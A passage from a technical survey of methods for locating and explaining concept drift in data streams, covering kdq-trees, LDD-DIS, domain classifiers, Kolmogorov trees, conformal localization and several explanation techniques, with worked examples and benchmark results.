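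The locus can be surprisingly large because its definition concerns shares of the data. If the shop's only change is to open a late-night counter that makes 200 of the 1,000 sales in the "after" window, the old regions keep their proportions but shrink to 320, 240 and 240 sales. A sale in one of these regions now has a 44% chance of coming from "after" instead of 50%, so every sale lies in the locus. Removing only the late-night sales would leave data that do not drift among themselves, but it would fail the second condition above because the share removed went from 0 to 20%. An analyst who cares only about the new customers would do better to compare the number of sales per day.

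### Segments: regions that change as a unit

A *drift segment* is a region inside which the data do not drift, though the region as a whole may become more or less common. Formally, P(T | X = x) is the same for every x in the segment. The shop with the late-night counter has two segments, the old sales and the new ones. A list of affected inputs would not show this distinction, because the shop's locus covers everything.

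In *Concept Drift Segmentation via Kolmogorov-Trees*, Hinder and Hammer illustrate the idea with sports news after a football club joins the Premier League. News about the league changes, and so does news about the club's home town, probably in a different way. Other news does not change. This gives three segments, and the two that changed lie in the locus.

In the original shop example, all three regions are segments if the pattern of sales inside each one stayed the same. The evening as a whole is not a segment, because small sales went from 50% to 75% of evening sales. Any part of a segment is also a segment, so one could cut the input space into thousands of them. Hinder and Hammer therefore call a segmentation optimal when it uses as few segments as possible. A segment need not be connected, so sales at breakfast and at midnight belong to the same segment if they rise and fall together.

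The locus of drift can be derived from a segmentation by combining all segments whose distribution over time differs from the overall one. The segmentation cannot be recovered from the locus, because the locus combines regions that grew with regions that shrank. The extra detail in a segmentation matters most when drift is continuous. Drift may then affect the entire input space, which makes the locus uninformative, even though some regions change early and others late.

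### Halving boxes: the kdq-tree

With real data, even an unaffected region would rarely split exactly 50 to 50. Once they have their windows, most localization algorithms therefore group nearby points, score how far each group's mix of dates departs from the overall mix, and normalize the scores, which means working out how large they could get by chance. These algorithms need only the inputs, whereas monitors that track a model's errors region by region also need labels. With categorical data, the grouping step is unnecessary. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* uses the existing categories and flags those that account for more than a set share of the total divergence.

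For numerical data, the oldest of these algorithms builds its groups by repeatedly cutting boxes in half. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams*, by Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues, uses a kdq-tree, which starts with one box around all the data. It cuts this box at the midpoint along the first feature, then each half at the midpoint along the second, and so on in rotation. It stops cutting a box when the box holds fewer than a set number of points (100 by default) or when all its sides have reached a minimum length. Cutting along one feature at a time keeps the number of boxes manageable, and cutting at the midpoint keeps them from becoming long and thin.

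Dasu and colleagues build the tree on the first window and count the points of both windows in the same boxes. They first test whether there is any drift at all. To do so they compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of counts, and compare it with the divergences between 500 pairs of artificial windows drawn from the first window's distribution. After an alarm, they score the boxes with Kulldorff's spatial scan statistic, which epidemiologists use to find areas with unusually high rates of disease. For a box with b of the n "before" points and a of the n "after" points, it is

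b log₂(b/a) + (n − b) log₂[(n − b)/(n − a)]

This is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence multiplied by n, with two bins, the box and everything outside it. If the tree's boxes matched the three regions in the shop, the scores would be 0 for daytime sales, 68 for small evening sales and 104 for large ones. The gap between the two evening regions is narrower than in the table at the start of this section because the table gives scores for single sales, while Kulldorff's statistic is for a whole region, and there are more small evening sales than large ones.

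To demonstrate the method, Dasu and colleagues drew a first window of 10,000 points from a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution. They drew a second window the same way, but threw out half of the points that fell inside a certain circle and kept drawing until they had 10,000. When they shaded the boxes produced by eight levels of cuts, which form a 16 by 16 grid, the circle was easy to see. The density changed across the whole square, though. The circle held about a third of the first window, so thinning it out while keeping the total at 10,000 raised the density everywhere else by about a fifth. The circle stands out because its density fell by about 40%, a larger change.

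The kdq-tree can find only regions that match its boxes, and it places the boxes without regard to dates. In the shop, the first cut on the hour might correctly separate day from evening. But if amounts range from 0 to 1,000 euros and the border between small and large sales is 50, the first three cuts on the amount fall at 500, 250 and 125. Until the cuts come close to 50, most evening sales are in the same box. If all of them are, the box holds 600 sales from each window and scores zero. Dasu and colleagues left open how to find the best region of any shape efficiently in a stream.

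This construction has two other weaknesses. The tree divides space finely only where the first window had many points, so a cluster that later appears in a formerly empty area falls into one big box. And when there are many features, the tree never splits on most of them. A window of 1,000 readings from the 29 pressure sensors in L-Town allows about four rounds of halving before boxes fall below 100 points, if each cut divides the points evenly. The tree would then form the groups without using the other 25 sensors.

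### Counting neighbours: LDD-DIS

A group can also form around each point. LDD-DIS, an algorithm from 2017, finds the nearest neighbours of every point in the two windows combined, by default 10% of all the data. For a "before" point and windows of equal size, the *local drift degree* is

δ = (number of "after" neighbours / number of "before" neighbours) − 1

The value δ is 0 when the neighbourhood has not changed. If all of a sale's neighbours lie in its own region, a small evening sale has a δ of about 450/300 − 1 = 0.5 and a large one about 150/300 − 1 = −0.5. For an "after" point, the algorithm inverts the ratio, which gives about −0.33 for a small evening sale and 1 for a large one.

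To set its thresholds, LDD-DIS shuffles the points between the two windows and recomputes δ for each point. It assumes that the shuffled scores follow a normal distribution centred on 0, which holds approximately for large neighbourhoods, and sets one threshold in each tail at 5%. Points whose original δ lies beyond either threshold count as lying in regions that became denser or sparser, and the rest as stable.

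Larger neighbourhoods reduce random variation but show less detail. With 200 neighbours, or 10% of the shop's 2,000 sales, the thresholds are about ±0.22, and both evening regions stand out clearly. With 20 neighbours, the ratio varies so much by chance that the thresholds widen to almost ±1, and the "before" sales in both regions would usually pass as stable. However, large neighbourhoods blur borders and can hide any affected region much smaller than themselves.

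The thresholds also guarantee some false alarms. With 5% in each tail, they flag about 10% of stable points, or around 80 of the 800 daytime sales. These errors tend to clump because nearby points share most of their neighbours and so get similar scores. A chance clump can look just like a small region of real drift.

LDD-DIS can follow a curved region because it does not require boxes. It assumes that the mix of dates is roughly constant within a ball around each point, and the shape of that ball depends on the distance measure. If the shop records amounts in cents and time in hours, two sales an hour apart are as close as two that differ by one cent, so the hour has almost no influence on which sales count as neighbours. Rescaling the features fixes that, but features unrelated to the drift still add distance between points that belong together.

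Dong, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Concept Drift Region Identification via Competence-based Discrepancy Distribution Estimation*, also object to fixed partitions, which give imprecise answers when coarse and take too much computation when fine. Their method starts from overlapping sets of similar cases, called related sets. It measures how much each set's weight differs between the windows, then spreads these differences over the input space with a smooth bump around each set's centre, producing a continuous map of where the change is concentrated. Because the method scales the map by the total difference, it would produce one even for pure noise, so a separate test must first establish that there is a change to map.

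### Learning to guess the date: model-based localization

The count of neighbours in LDD-DIS is a prediction in disguise. A δ of 0.5 means that 60% of the neighbours come from "after", which is exactly what a nearest-neighbour classifier would give as the probability that the point itself does. Hinder and colleagues generalized this in their 2022 paper by showing that drift localization reduces to supervised learning. Almost any classifier that outputs probabilities can do the job. Their method, model-based drift localization, goes as follows:

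1. **Train a domain classifier.** To score a point, use a classifier trained without it. A flexible model can memorize the dates of its training points, and would then date them all confidently even if nothing had changed.
2. **Compute the informativity.** This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the classifier's prediction for the point and the overall share of each window, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
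3. **Test it.** Run a permutation test on each point's informativity, training the classifier again after each shuffle of the dates.

For two equally large windows, the informativity equals the bits in the shop table (0, 0.029 and 0.082). *One or two things we know about concept drift* shows that a point's informativity is above zero if and only if the point lies in the minimal drift locus, and that the average over all points is zero if and only if there is no drift. In the shop, the average is 0.029 bits. These guarantees hold for the true probabilities, which a trained classifier only approximates, so the permutation test is still necessary. For nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests, a formula can replace the shuffling.

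A decision tree trained to predict the window has an advantage over the kdq-tree because it uses dates to form the groups. Separating small from large evening sales helps it predict the window, because one kind became more common and the other less. It can also ignore features that do not help, so irrelevant sensors do less damage than in LDD-DIS.

This advantage requires more data because, as Hinder and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper, points used to draw a group's borders cannot also be used to test it fairly. Suppose the shop uses half of its 2,000 sales to grow a tree with 20 leaves and the other half to test them. Each leaf then gets about 50 test sales. In a leaf of small evening sales, around 30 of the 50 would come from "after", and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. With 200 test sales and the same proportions, it would do so less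 than one time in a hundred. When data is limited, the analyst must therefore trade off how well the groups are placed against how many test points each contains. The conformal method proposed in the same paper eases this trade-off by using held-out points only to calibrate the classifier's scores.

The choice of classifier limits the shapes of region the method can find. Nearest neighbours uses balls, while decision trees use boxes with sides parallel to the axes, placed where the dates differ. In a logistic regression, the chance of "after" rises steadily in one direction, so the model cannot outline a hole in the middle of the data. In the shop, a logistic regression on hour and amount would give small sales a higher chance of "after" even in the daytime, unless someone added a term combining the two features. The result would wrongly indicate drift among customers whose behaviour had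 not changed.

### Splitting on time itself: segmentation trees

The two-window methods depend on where the analyst cuts the record. Suppose the shop's analyst cuts too late, so that half of the "before" window already follows the new pattern. That window then holds about 375 small and 225 large evening sales. The information about time drops from 0.029 to 0.006 bits for the small sales and from 0.082 to 0.029 bits for the large ones. The locus is the same but much harder to find. The usual advice is to run a detector that estimates when the change happened, and then localize the drift.

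Hinder and Hammer avoid the cut by keeping each point's time stamp. Their *Kolmogorov trees* are decision trees that divide the input space where the distribution of time stamps differs most. At each step, the algorithm considers many ways of splitting the points in two, such as by whether the amount is below or above 50 euros. It applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the time stamps on the two sides of each split and keeps the split with the smallest p-value. The test therefore compares time stamps between two sets of values, rather than a feature's values between two periods as it does when used on single features.

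Suppose the shop's sales arrive at a steady rate and the change comes halfway through the record, though the analyst doesn't know when it happened. Splitting by day and evening doesn't help at first, because both kinds of sale are spread evenly over the record. Splitting by amount works better, because 44% of the small sales and 62% of the large ones have occurred by the halfway point, a gap of 0.17. The tree therefore splits on the amount first.

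Next, the tree can split both the small and the large sales by hour. Among small sales, 50% of the daytime ones and 40% of the evening ones fall in the first half of the record. Among large sales, the figures are 50% and 67%. With these counts, both splits have p-values below 0.01, the threshold Hinder and Hammer use for stopping, so the tree ends up with four leaves. Small and large daytime sales have the same distribution over time and so belong to one segment, but this tree cannot represent them as a single leaf. Merging their two leaves recovers the three regions in the table.

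The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap over all dates, so the user doesn't have to supply the halfway point. The date with the largest gap can differ between splits. For example, one group of products may change in March and another in October.

A simpler tree could compare the average date on each side of a split. Hinder and Hammer reject this because very different patterns can have the same average. For example, over a calendar year, a shop sells snow shovels mostly in the first and last months and sunscreen mostly in the middle. The average sale date is around midsummer for both, even though they sell at different times of year. Comparing sales before July with sales after July would also miss the difference.

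A segment must contain no drift, but often no single split can achieve this on both sides. If one product sells only in spring, a second only in summer and a third only in autumn, and they lie in that order along some feature, any one cut leaves two of them together on one side. Choosing the split with the largest difference lets the tree make progress one cut at a time. Hinder and Hammer prove that, with enough data, trees grown this way can approximate the true distribution of time for each input as closely as one likes.

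An ordinary regression tree can also find the regions that changed, as Hinder and colleagues showed in 2023. The tree predicts the date T together with T², T³ and further powers, because predicting T alone would bring back the problem with averages. Two regions with the same average date usually differ in the average of some higher power. If there are only two dates, "before" and "after", the higher powers add no information, and the tree becomes a domain classifier.

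Segmentation trees share the limits of other trees. Their regions are boxes, so they approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase of small boxes, each containing few points. The stopping threshold is also more lenient than it looks, because the algorithm keeps the smallest of many p-values at each step. A leaf therefore needs a new test, on data not used to grow the tree, before it is treated as a region that changed.

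## How reliably can the changed region be found?

Nobody knows the true drift locus of a real stream, so researchers test localization methods on data with drift they introduced themselves. *One or two things we know about concept drift* contains the most direct comparison of region methods, covering the kdq-tree, LDD-DIS and model-based localization with random forests.

### Three methods on a shifted square

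The "before" window in this comparison contains points spread evenly over a unit square. In the "after" window, the square has moved a short way along its diagonal. Where the two squares overlap, the data are equally dense in both windows, so a point's position doesn't indicate which window it came from. A point outside the overlap can come from only one window. The drift locus is therefore the area the squares do not share, which forms two thin L-shaped strips. If the square moves by 0.05 in each direction, the strips hold about 10% of the points.

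Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer varied the length of the shift and the number of points, added pure-noise features, and rotated the data so that the edges of the square were no longer parallel to the axes. They gave every method the true date of the change, which an operator usually doesn't know.

The kdq-tree did only slightly better than chance at every setting, and LDD-DIS rarely reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6. The forests did best, and on unrotated data their scores rose to nearly perfect as the number of points increased. Rotation cut their scores sharply, and more data then helped only moderately.

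The kdq-tree runs out of points before its boxes are as narrow as the strips. A side of length 1 must be halved four times to reach about 0.06, roughly the width of a strip. With five features, a common setting in the experiments, the tree halves the same feature only every fifth cut, so the fourth halving comes at cut 16. But after eight cuts, a window of 250 points is down to about one point per box. The tree has to stop well before then, while its boxes still mix a few points from the strips with many from the overlap. More data helps slowly, because doubling the number of points allows only one more cut.

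The neighbourhoods in LDD-DIS cause a similar problem. By default, each one holds 10% of the data. If the data fill a five-dimensional cube evenly, a smaller cube that holds 10% of them has sides 63% as long. The neighbourhood of a point in a strip therefore reaches far into the overlap, where the dates are evenly mixed. Rotation has little effect on LDD-DIS because a full rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged.

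If the edge of a strip runs parallel to an axis, a forest can isolate part of the strip with one cut and leave out the noise features. After a rotation, the edge depends on a combination of all the features. Each tree must then approximate the edge with a staircase of small boxes, and it can't leave out any feature because the drift is spread across all of them.

These scores come from one artificial dataset with mostly weak drift, and all three methods improved steadily as the shift grew, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the methods would find a large change. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer conclude instead that localization must be hard if the methods struggle with such simple data. The forests' sensitivity to rotation, though, probably carries over to other data, because it follows from how trees split the input space. For example, a change in how two sensors relate to each other often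 has a diagonal edge.

### Drawing borders and testing them

The forests do better because they use the dates to draw borders, but this leaves fewer points for testing the groups. Correcting for multiple tests makes the shortage worse. If an analyst grows a tree with 25 leaves on half of a set of 500 images and tests the leaves on the other half, each leaf gets about ten test images, and the Bonferroni threshold for 25 tests is 0.002. A leaf with ten test images passes only if they all come from the same window, since even a nine-to-one split has a p-value of about 0.02.

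Setting aside more images for testing would leave fewer for drawing the borders. The kdq-tree and LDD-DIS form their groups without using the dates, and they can perform badly as a result. The conformal method that Hinder and colleagues proposed in 2026 doesn't use groups.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, whereas an ordinary classifier gives one answer with no guarantee that it is right. It needs a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used to train the classifier.

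Suppose a classifier sorts photos into cats and dogs, and the calibration set includes 99 cats. The classifier gives each photo a score for how much it looks like a cat. To decide whether a new photo could be a cat, we compare its score with those of the 99 known cats. The conformal p-value for "cat" is

(1 + number of calibration cats that score no higher than the new photo) / (1 + number of calibration cats)

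If only two of the 99 cats score that low, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. For 95% confidence, the set of answers includes "cat" only if the p-value is above 0.05, so here it leaves "cat" out. The same calculation with the calibration dogs and their "dog" scores determines whether the set includes "dog".

If the new photo really is a cat, it is one of 100 cats, and its score is equally likely to have any rank among them. The chance that its p-value is 0.05 or less is therefore at most 5%. This holds even for a bad classifier, which would produce larger sets, often containing both answers. The main requirement is that the new cat and the calibration cats are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution.

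### Conformal localization

For drift localization, the two classes are "before" and "after". An unaffected point fits equally well into both windows, so conformal prediction should rarely rule out either. If it does rule one out, that is evidence that the point lies in the drift locus. The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Draw a bootstrap sample.** Draw as many points as the data contain, at random and with replacement. Some points come up several times and about 37% do not come up at all.
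2. **Train a domain classifier** on the points drawn.
3. **Calibrate on the points left out.** Compute two conformal p-values for each left-out point, one for "before" and one for "after", by comparing its score with those of the other left-out points from that window.
4. **Take the smaller p-value.** A small value means that the point would be unusual in at least one of the windows.
5. **Repeat, then take the median.** The final p-value of a point is the median over all the bootstraps that left it out. This amounts to a majority vote on whether the point drifted.

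With 500 images, each bootstrap sample leaves out about 184, or 92 from each window. The method can compare each image with all 92, whereas a leaf in the example above had only ten test images. It also works with any classifier that outputs scores, including neural networks, which don't divide the data into groups.

The p-values should be interpreted with some caution. With 92 calibration images per window, none can be much below 0.01, so no single image could pass a Bonferroni correction for 500 tests. Because the method takes the smaller of two p-values, a single classifier could give up to 10% of the points a value of 0.05 or less even if nothing had drifted. Taking the median across classifiers can change that rate, depending on how much they agree. Hinder and colleagues evaluated the method by ROC-AUC, which does not show how many false alarms a given threshold produces.

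### Tests on images

The comparison of the conformal method with its predecessors used three collections of images, with 500 runs on each. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and NINCO contains photographs of objects. In each run on these two collections, one randomly chosen class of image appeared in both the "before" and "after" windows, another only in the "before" window, and a third only in the "after" window.

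Fish-Head, a new benchmark, has a subtler change. It contains photographs of ten kinds of things, including churches, parachutes and tench, a freshwater fish. Only the tench photographs drift. The fish face one way in the "before" window and the other way in the "after" window. For NINCO and Fish-Head, Hinder and colleagues first used DINOv2, a vision network, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers summarizing its content.

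| Benchmark | Images per window | Drifting images in total | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 60 | 10 | Conformal, with a neural network |
| NINCO | 60 | 10 | Conformal, with a neural network |
| Fish-Head | 250 | 98 | Conformal, with decision trees |

Fish-Head has larger windows because no method beat chance on it with fewer images. A linear boundary in the DINOv2 features separates the fish that face left from those that face right, but the methods needed many examples to find it.

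The conformal method performed best on all three benchmarks, but not with the same classifier on each. With a neural network, it did worse on Fish-Head than an older method that used decision trees and a permutation test. With decision trees, it did poorly on Fashion-MNIST. An operator cannot compute the ROC-AUC on a real stream, but can reasonably choose the classifier that best predicts the dates of held-out points.

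Decision trees also needed many more bootstraps than the neural network. On Fish-Head, the neural network stopped improving after about 30. The trees were still improving after 300, and with 5,000 they reached a median ROC-AUC of about 0.90. The comparison in the table used 100 bootstraps to limit computing time.

### Does the choice of windows decide the answer?

In all these tests, one window contained only old data and the other only new data. On a real stream, the analyst does not know where to cut, and Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that the detected drift is partly a product of that choice. An experiment in the preprint of *One or two things we know about concept drift* supports this. It compared samples of 250 points in which the change fell at the cut with samples in which it fell at a random point. Three two-window detectors did much better when the change was at the cut, and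 their results varied much less.

A badly placed cut can hide a change completely. Suppose a stream goes from state A to state B and back to A, and the cut falls in the middle of B. Both windows then contain the same mixture of A and B, so no input is more typical of one window than of the other, and the drift locus is empty.

In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) worked out exactly which changes go undetected under each way of choosing windows. If two adjacent windows of equal length slide along the stream, the undetectable changes are those that repeat with a period equal to that length. Each window then contains one full cycle wherever it starts, so the two windows have the same distribution, and neither more data nor a better distance measure can reveal the change.

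Simulations confirmed this on streams of 1,000 points with sliding windows of 100. When the drift repeated every 100 points, the smallest p-value in the stream was between 0.27 and 0.39 in 80% of runs. The same test gave p-values close to zero when it compared the sliding window with a fixed window of the first 150 points. Using several kinds of window together therefore misses fewer changes, because a change goes undetected only if every kind misses it.

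An analyst can also benefit from a method that does not detect certain changes. The one-week windows in L-Town worked well because they do not pick up the weekly pattern of water use.

Any two windows have exactly one correct drift locus. Gower-Winter and colleagues are right that the locus depends on the windows, but it is not arbitrary, because choosing the windows is part of choosing the question, such as how this week differs from last week. Their experiments measured the accuracy of classifiers on changing streams, not localization, and they call for more work on where and how drift occurs.

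The comparison is harder when the analyst wants to compare the data before and after a single event but does not know its date. A detector can estimate the date, but an estimate alone does not show how far off it might be. *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) provides a set of dates that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Its method, CONCH, tests each possible date. If the change happened on that date, shuffling the earlier points among themselves, and the later points among themselves, would not alter their joint distribution. CONCH scores how plausible the date looks in the real data and again after many such shuffles. It rejects the date if the real score is unusually low compared with the shuffled ones. The remaining dates form the set.

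An analyst could end the "before" window at the earliest date in a 95% set and start the "after" window at the latest. With a probability of at least 95%, neither window would then mix old and new data, but the analyst would have to leave out the data in between. This guarantee requires a single abrupt change and exchangeable data on each side of it, so it would not hold for the L-Town pressures, which follow daily cycles and depend on the readings just before them.

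Another option is to avoid splitting the data into time windows, as DAWIDD does for detection and Kolmogorov trees do for localization. Hinder and colleagues note that detectors like DAWIDD do not have the blind spots of two-window methods. But according to the preprint of the survey, DAWIDD usually needs more data to reach the same certainty.

### What can a practitioner rely on?

Localization methods are most reliable for deciding what to inspect first. How much a ranking helps depends on how common the drift is. Suppose the scores of drifting and non-drifting points are each normally distributed, with the same spread. In Fish-Head, where 98 of 500 images drift, a method with a ROC-AUC of 0.90 would place about 65 drifting images in its top 98. A method with a ROC-AUC of 0.60 would place about 28 there, compared with about 19 for a random choice. If 100 of 10,000 points drift, a method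 with a ROC-AUC of 0.90 would place only about 27 of them in its top 100.

The survey advises practitioners to establish when the change happened before looking for where, to use as much data as possible, and to leave out irrelevant features. If the drift may lie in the relationships between features, it recommends transforming the features before using trees. Practitioners can also test the method on their own data. Comparing two windows from a period with no important changes shows how high the top scores get anyway. Adding an artificial change of realistic size to one of those windows shows whether the method would find it.

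Waiting for an alarm before looking for the changed region is risky, because a detector may miss a change that affects few cases. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) simulated drift in randomly chosen subgroups and found that common detectors can miss it when the subgroup is small. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2023), which compared nine detectors, also describes partial drift as hard to identify accurately. Even if a model starts to get every case wrong in a group that makes up 1% of the data, its overall error rises by at most one percentage point, so a detector that tracks overall error may miss the change. Operators who know in advance which small groups matter can monitor each one separately, with a correction for the number of tests.

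## How can a located change be explained to a person?

Suppose a localization method marks 400 of a month's pictures from a zoo's webcams as affected by drift. The keeper knows where to look, but still has to go through all 400 to find out what they have in common. It would be more useful to hear that gray foxes have replaced the red ones. Hinder and colleagues use this example in their 2023 paper on explaining drift.

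A good explanation leaves out most of the detail, but which details it can omit depends on the reader. The keeper wants to know about the species, while an engineer who maintains a classifier for the pictures wants to know which pictures to relabel. This is why Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer hold that drift explanation, unlike localization, has no single formal definition.

### Explaining a model that dates the data

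Hinder and colleagues turn the problem into one that other researchers have already studied at length. Their scheme, model-based drift explanation, has two steps:

1. **Train a model to estimate when a data point was recorded.** With two windows, this is the domain classifier that also serves for localization.
2. **Explain that model** with any of the existing methods for explaining machine learning models.

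P(T | X) contains all the information about the drift, so a model that estimates it well captures everything that needs explaining. Some explanation methods describe the whole model, while others explain its output for a single data point. To use a single-point method, the algorithm clusters the drifting points and explains one typical point from each cluster.

Many drift detectors also contain a model that could be explained, but the explanation may miss some of what changed, because a detector can succeed by using one drifting feature and ignoring the rest. Suppose the zoo installed a new camera on the day the foxes changed, and its pictures have a slight blue tint. A detector could raise a correct alarm from the tint alone, and an explanation of the detector would leave out the foxes. Localization is a harder task, because the model has to estimate the dates of individual pictures.

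This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a domain classifier, like the first forest in DF-Locate, can ignore the foxes if the tint alone is enough to tell when each picture was taken.

### Readable models and lists of features

The simplest explanation is a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree. For the shop with the price rise, a tree could show that daytime sales did not change, while small evening sales became more common and large ones less common. A tree is not readable if it has hundreds of leaves or splits on the brightness of single pixels.

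Permutation importance ranks the features instead. The analyst shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much worse the model becomes. In the earlier example with two yes/no features, A and B, the domain classifier was right 65% of the time because A and B agreed more often after the drift. Shuffling A removes this pattern and lowers the accuracy to 50%, so A gets an importance of 15 points. B also gets 15 points, although the two features together raise accuracy only 15 points above guessing.

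Shapley values avoid this double counting. Neither feature helps alone, so whichever one the analyst adds second gets all 15 points. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 7.5 points. Both methods correctly identify A and B, but neither shows that the change was in how often the two features agree.

Hinder and colleagues tested feature rankings on seven standard datasets by altering between one and five features partway through a stream of 1,000 points. They measured how well permutation importance ranked the altered features above the others. With a small neural network, the ROC-AUC was 0.95 when they set one feature to zero and 0.77 when they set five to zero. When they shuffled the values of one feature, which changes only its relationships with other features, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.59. With a linear model, it was about 0.5 in every condition, no better than a random ranking. The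 linear model probably could not learn these drifts, so its importances contained no information about them.

An operator also can't tell from a ranking what to do. For this purpose, *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a drift-reversing intervention, a set of features that someone could control to bring back the data of an earlier period. To look for one, the method adds time to the causal graph as a variable that affects others but has no causes itself. The features with an arrow directly from time are those whose mechanisms changed. For example, if a street is dry in the evening because a timer has switched off the sprinkler, the arrow from time leads to the sprinkler, and the remedy is to switch it on.

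Komnick and colleagues tested this on simulated changes to census and school data, with ten runs each. When women became more likely to work in technical jobs, the method linked time to occupation in nine runs. When girls joined a school support programme, it identified the support feature in all ten. These results are encouraging because the method found the changes even though the algorithm that learned the graph was poor at the rest of it, getting only 8 of 26 arrows right on the original school data. But the changes were abrupt, and affected at most three features in the scenarios with reported results.

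### Marking the important parts of one example

For an image, the analyst can mark the pixels that matter most to the model. A saliency map does this with derivatives, which measure how much the model's output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Derivatives can pick up small irregularities in the fitted model that are unrelated to the drift. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) records the model's output on many variations of the image and fits a surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is a simple, usually linear model that approximates the original only near that image. This smooths out some of the irregularities, but the result depends on how the analyst makes the variations.

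In one demonstration, Hinder and colleagues built a stream from images of handwritten strokes. Half of the images in the "before" window showed a vertical line, and half of those in the "after" window showed a horizontal one. The remaining images in both windows showed crosses, which did not drift. They trained a forest of randomized trees to predict when each image arrived, then applied LIME to the forest. The resulting heat maps correctly linked pixels along the vertical midline to "before" and pixels to its left and right to "after".

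Heat maps show where the data changed but not how. If one marks a fox, a viewer can't tell from the map alone whether the foxes changed colour or disappeared.

### Contrasting pairs

A contrasting pair shows the effect of the drift directly. It consists of one data point and a similar one that the model assigns to the other window. Hinder, Artelt and colleagues (2022), in *Contrasting Explanation of Concept Drift*, compare it to showing two pictures from the same webcam, one with a new building and one without. Given a data point x, the method looks for the x′ that minimizes

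loss(h(x′), y) + C × d(x′, x)

where h is the model and y the other window. The loss is large if the model does not assign x′ to y, d measures how far x′ is from x, and C sets the balance between the two. Such an x′ is called a counterfactual.

Without constraints, this search can return an unrealistic image in which a few altered pixels change the model's prediction. One remedy is to search only real data points, so that x′ is the nearest one that the model assigns to the other window. Another is to require that x′ have a minimum probability under the data distribution.

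In the 2022 paper, Hinder and colleagues tested whether such pairs identify a faulty sensor in weather data from Nebraska. They altered one feature in one of two windows of 500 points, then flagged the features that the counterfactuals changed unusually often. Over 100 runs, the mean F1 was 1.00 when they set the feature to zero, 0.90 when they shifted it and 0.87 when they added noise. When they simulated localization errors by marking 40% of the points as non-drifting, the score for noise fell to 0.80 and the other two barely changed. The explanations can therefore still identify the faulty sensor when the localizer misses many points. The test did not cover several features changing at once.

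Another experiment used a stream of handwritten digits in which 1, 3 and 4 appeared before the drift and 7, 8 and 4 after it. The method showed pairs made up of 1, 3, 7 and 8, and correctly left out 4. In the 2023 version of this experiment, 1 tended to be paired with 7, and 3 with 8. These pairs reflect only which images look alike. Nothing in the stream connects a particular old digit with a particular new one, so the pairs don't mean that the 1s turned into 7s.

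Hinder and colleagues used photographs of dogs, cats, hamsters, wolves and foxes, with red foxes only before the drift and gray foxes only after it. A neural network turned the photographs into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize their content. Decision trees found the drift in the embeddings, and an image generator turned the counterfactuals back into pictures. The fox's fur changed from red to gray while its posture stayed nearly the same. However, the generator works with known classes of image, and this drift replaced one class with another. Hinder and colleagues doubt that the method would do as well on a drift that suits the generator less.

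Contrasting pairs suit an abrupt change between two periods. When there are many periods, it is unclear which one to contrast a data point with. The pairs are also slow to compute, and each shows only one case.

### When the features mean nothing

An embedding may have thousands of dimensions, none of which has a name. A ranking that puts dimension 812 first helps nobody. Roberts, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Concept Drift*, therefore translate the drift into visual parts that recur across the images:

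1. **Embed the images** with a pretrained network and train a domain classifier on the embeddings.
2. **Find recurring parts.** The method cuts the images into patches and factorizes their embeddings, so that each patch becomes a mixture of a few shared components. It finds ten components for each window.
3. **Find the decisive part of each image.** It masks different components and measures how much the classifier's output varies.
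4. **Count.** A chart shows how often each component was the decisive one before and after the drift, next to a patch that illustrates it.

In a stream of 500 pictures of wolves and foxes, the components that appeared only before the drift corresponded to the body of a red wolf and the head and fur of an arctic fox. Those that appeared only afterwards showed white wolves and gray foxes. The faces of timber wolves and red foxes, which did not drift, appeared both before and after. A reader can review the whole stream quickly, but has to look at the patches to name each component.

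To check the chart, Roberts and colleagues used it as a classifier that dates each image by its decisive component alone. On two kinds of stream, it agreed with the domain classifier 83% and 85% of the time. The domain classifier itself was right for about 80% of the images, which is close to the maximum if a third of the images belong to classes that appear equally in both windows. Even a perfect classifier would date only about half of those images correctly, so its overall accuracy would be about 83%.

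A change can also be explained using attributes that already have names. In *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, Basci, Greco and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of faces, but left out all men with earrings. When they later added those photographs, the network's accuracy on them was 89%, compared with 98% on photographs like those used in training. They then fitted a decision tree to separate the new photographs from the rest by attributes such as beard, lipstick and earrings. Under its rules, a photograph without earrings has not drifted, while one with earrings, a beard and no lipstick has. A tree with five levels correctly classified about 97% of the photographs as drifted or not.

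The tree relied on attributes that people had labelled by hand, but Basci and colleagues also tried two ways of recognizing them automatically from the network's internal activations. Both had an accuracy of 0.00 for earrings on the drifted photographs. Men's earrings are small, and the training data contained no examples of them. An automatic version of the tree would therefore have missed the one attribute that explains the drift. This is a serious problem for any method that describes new data in a vocabulary learned from old data. A fixed list of attributes has a similar weakness, because the true cause may not be on it.

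### Describing the difference in words

A language model can choose its own vocabulary. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, search for a sentence that is true more often of one set of texts than of another, such as "is optimistic about the pandemic". They score a sentence by taking one random text from each set and asking how often the sentence fits the text from the second set better. The sentence thus acts as a domain classifier that people can read. The search has three stages:

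1. **Select.** An ordinary classifier learns which set each text comes from. The method then favours texts that the classifier places confidently, because typical examples make the difference easier to see.
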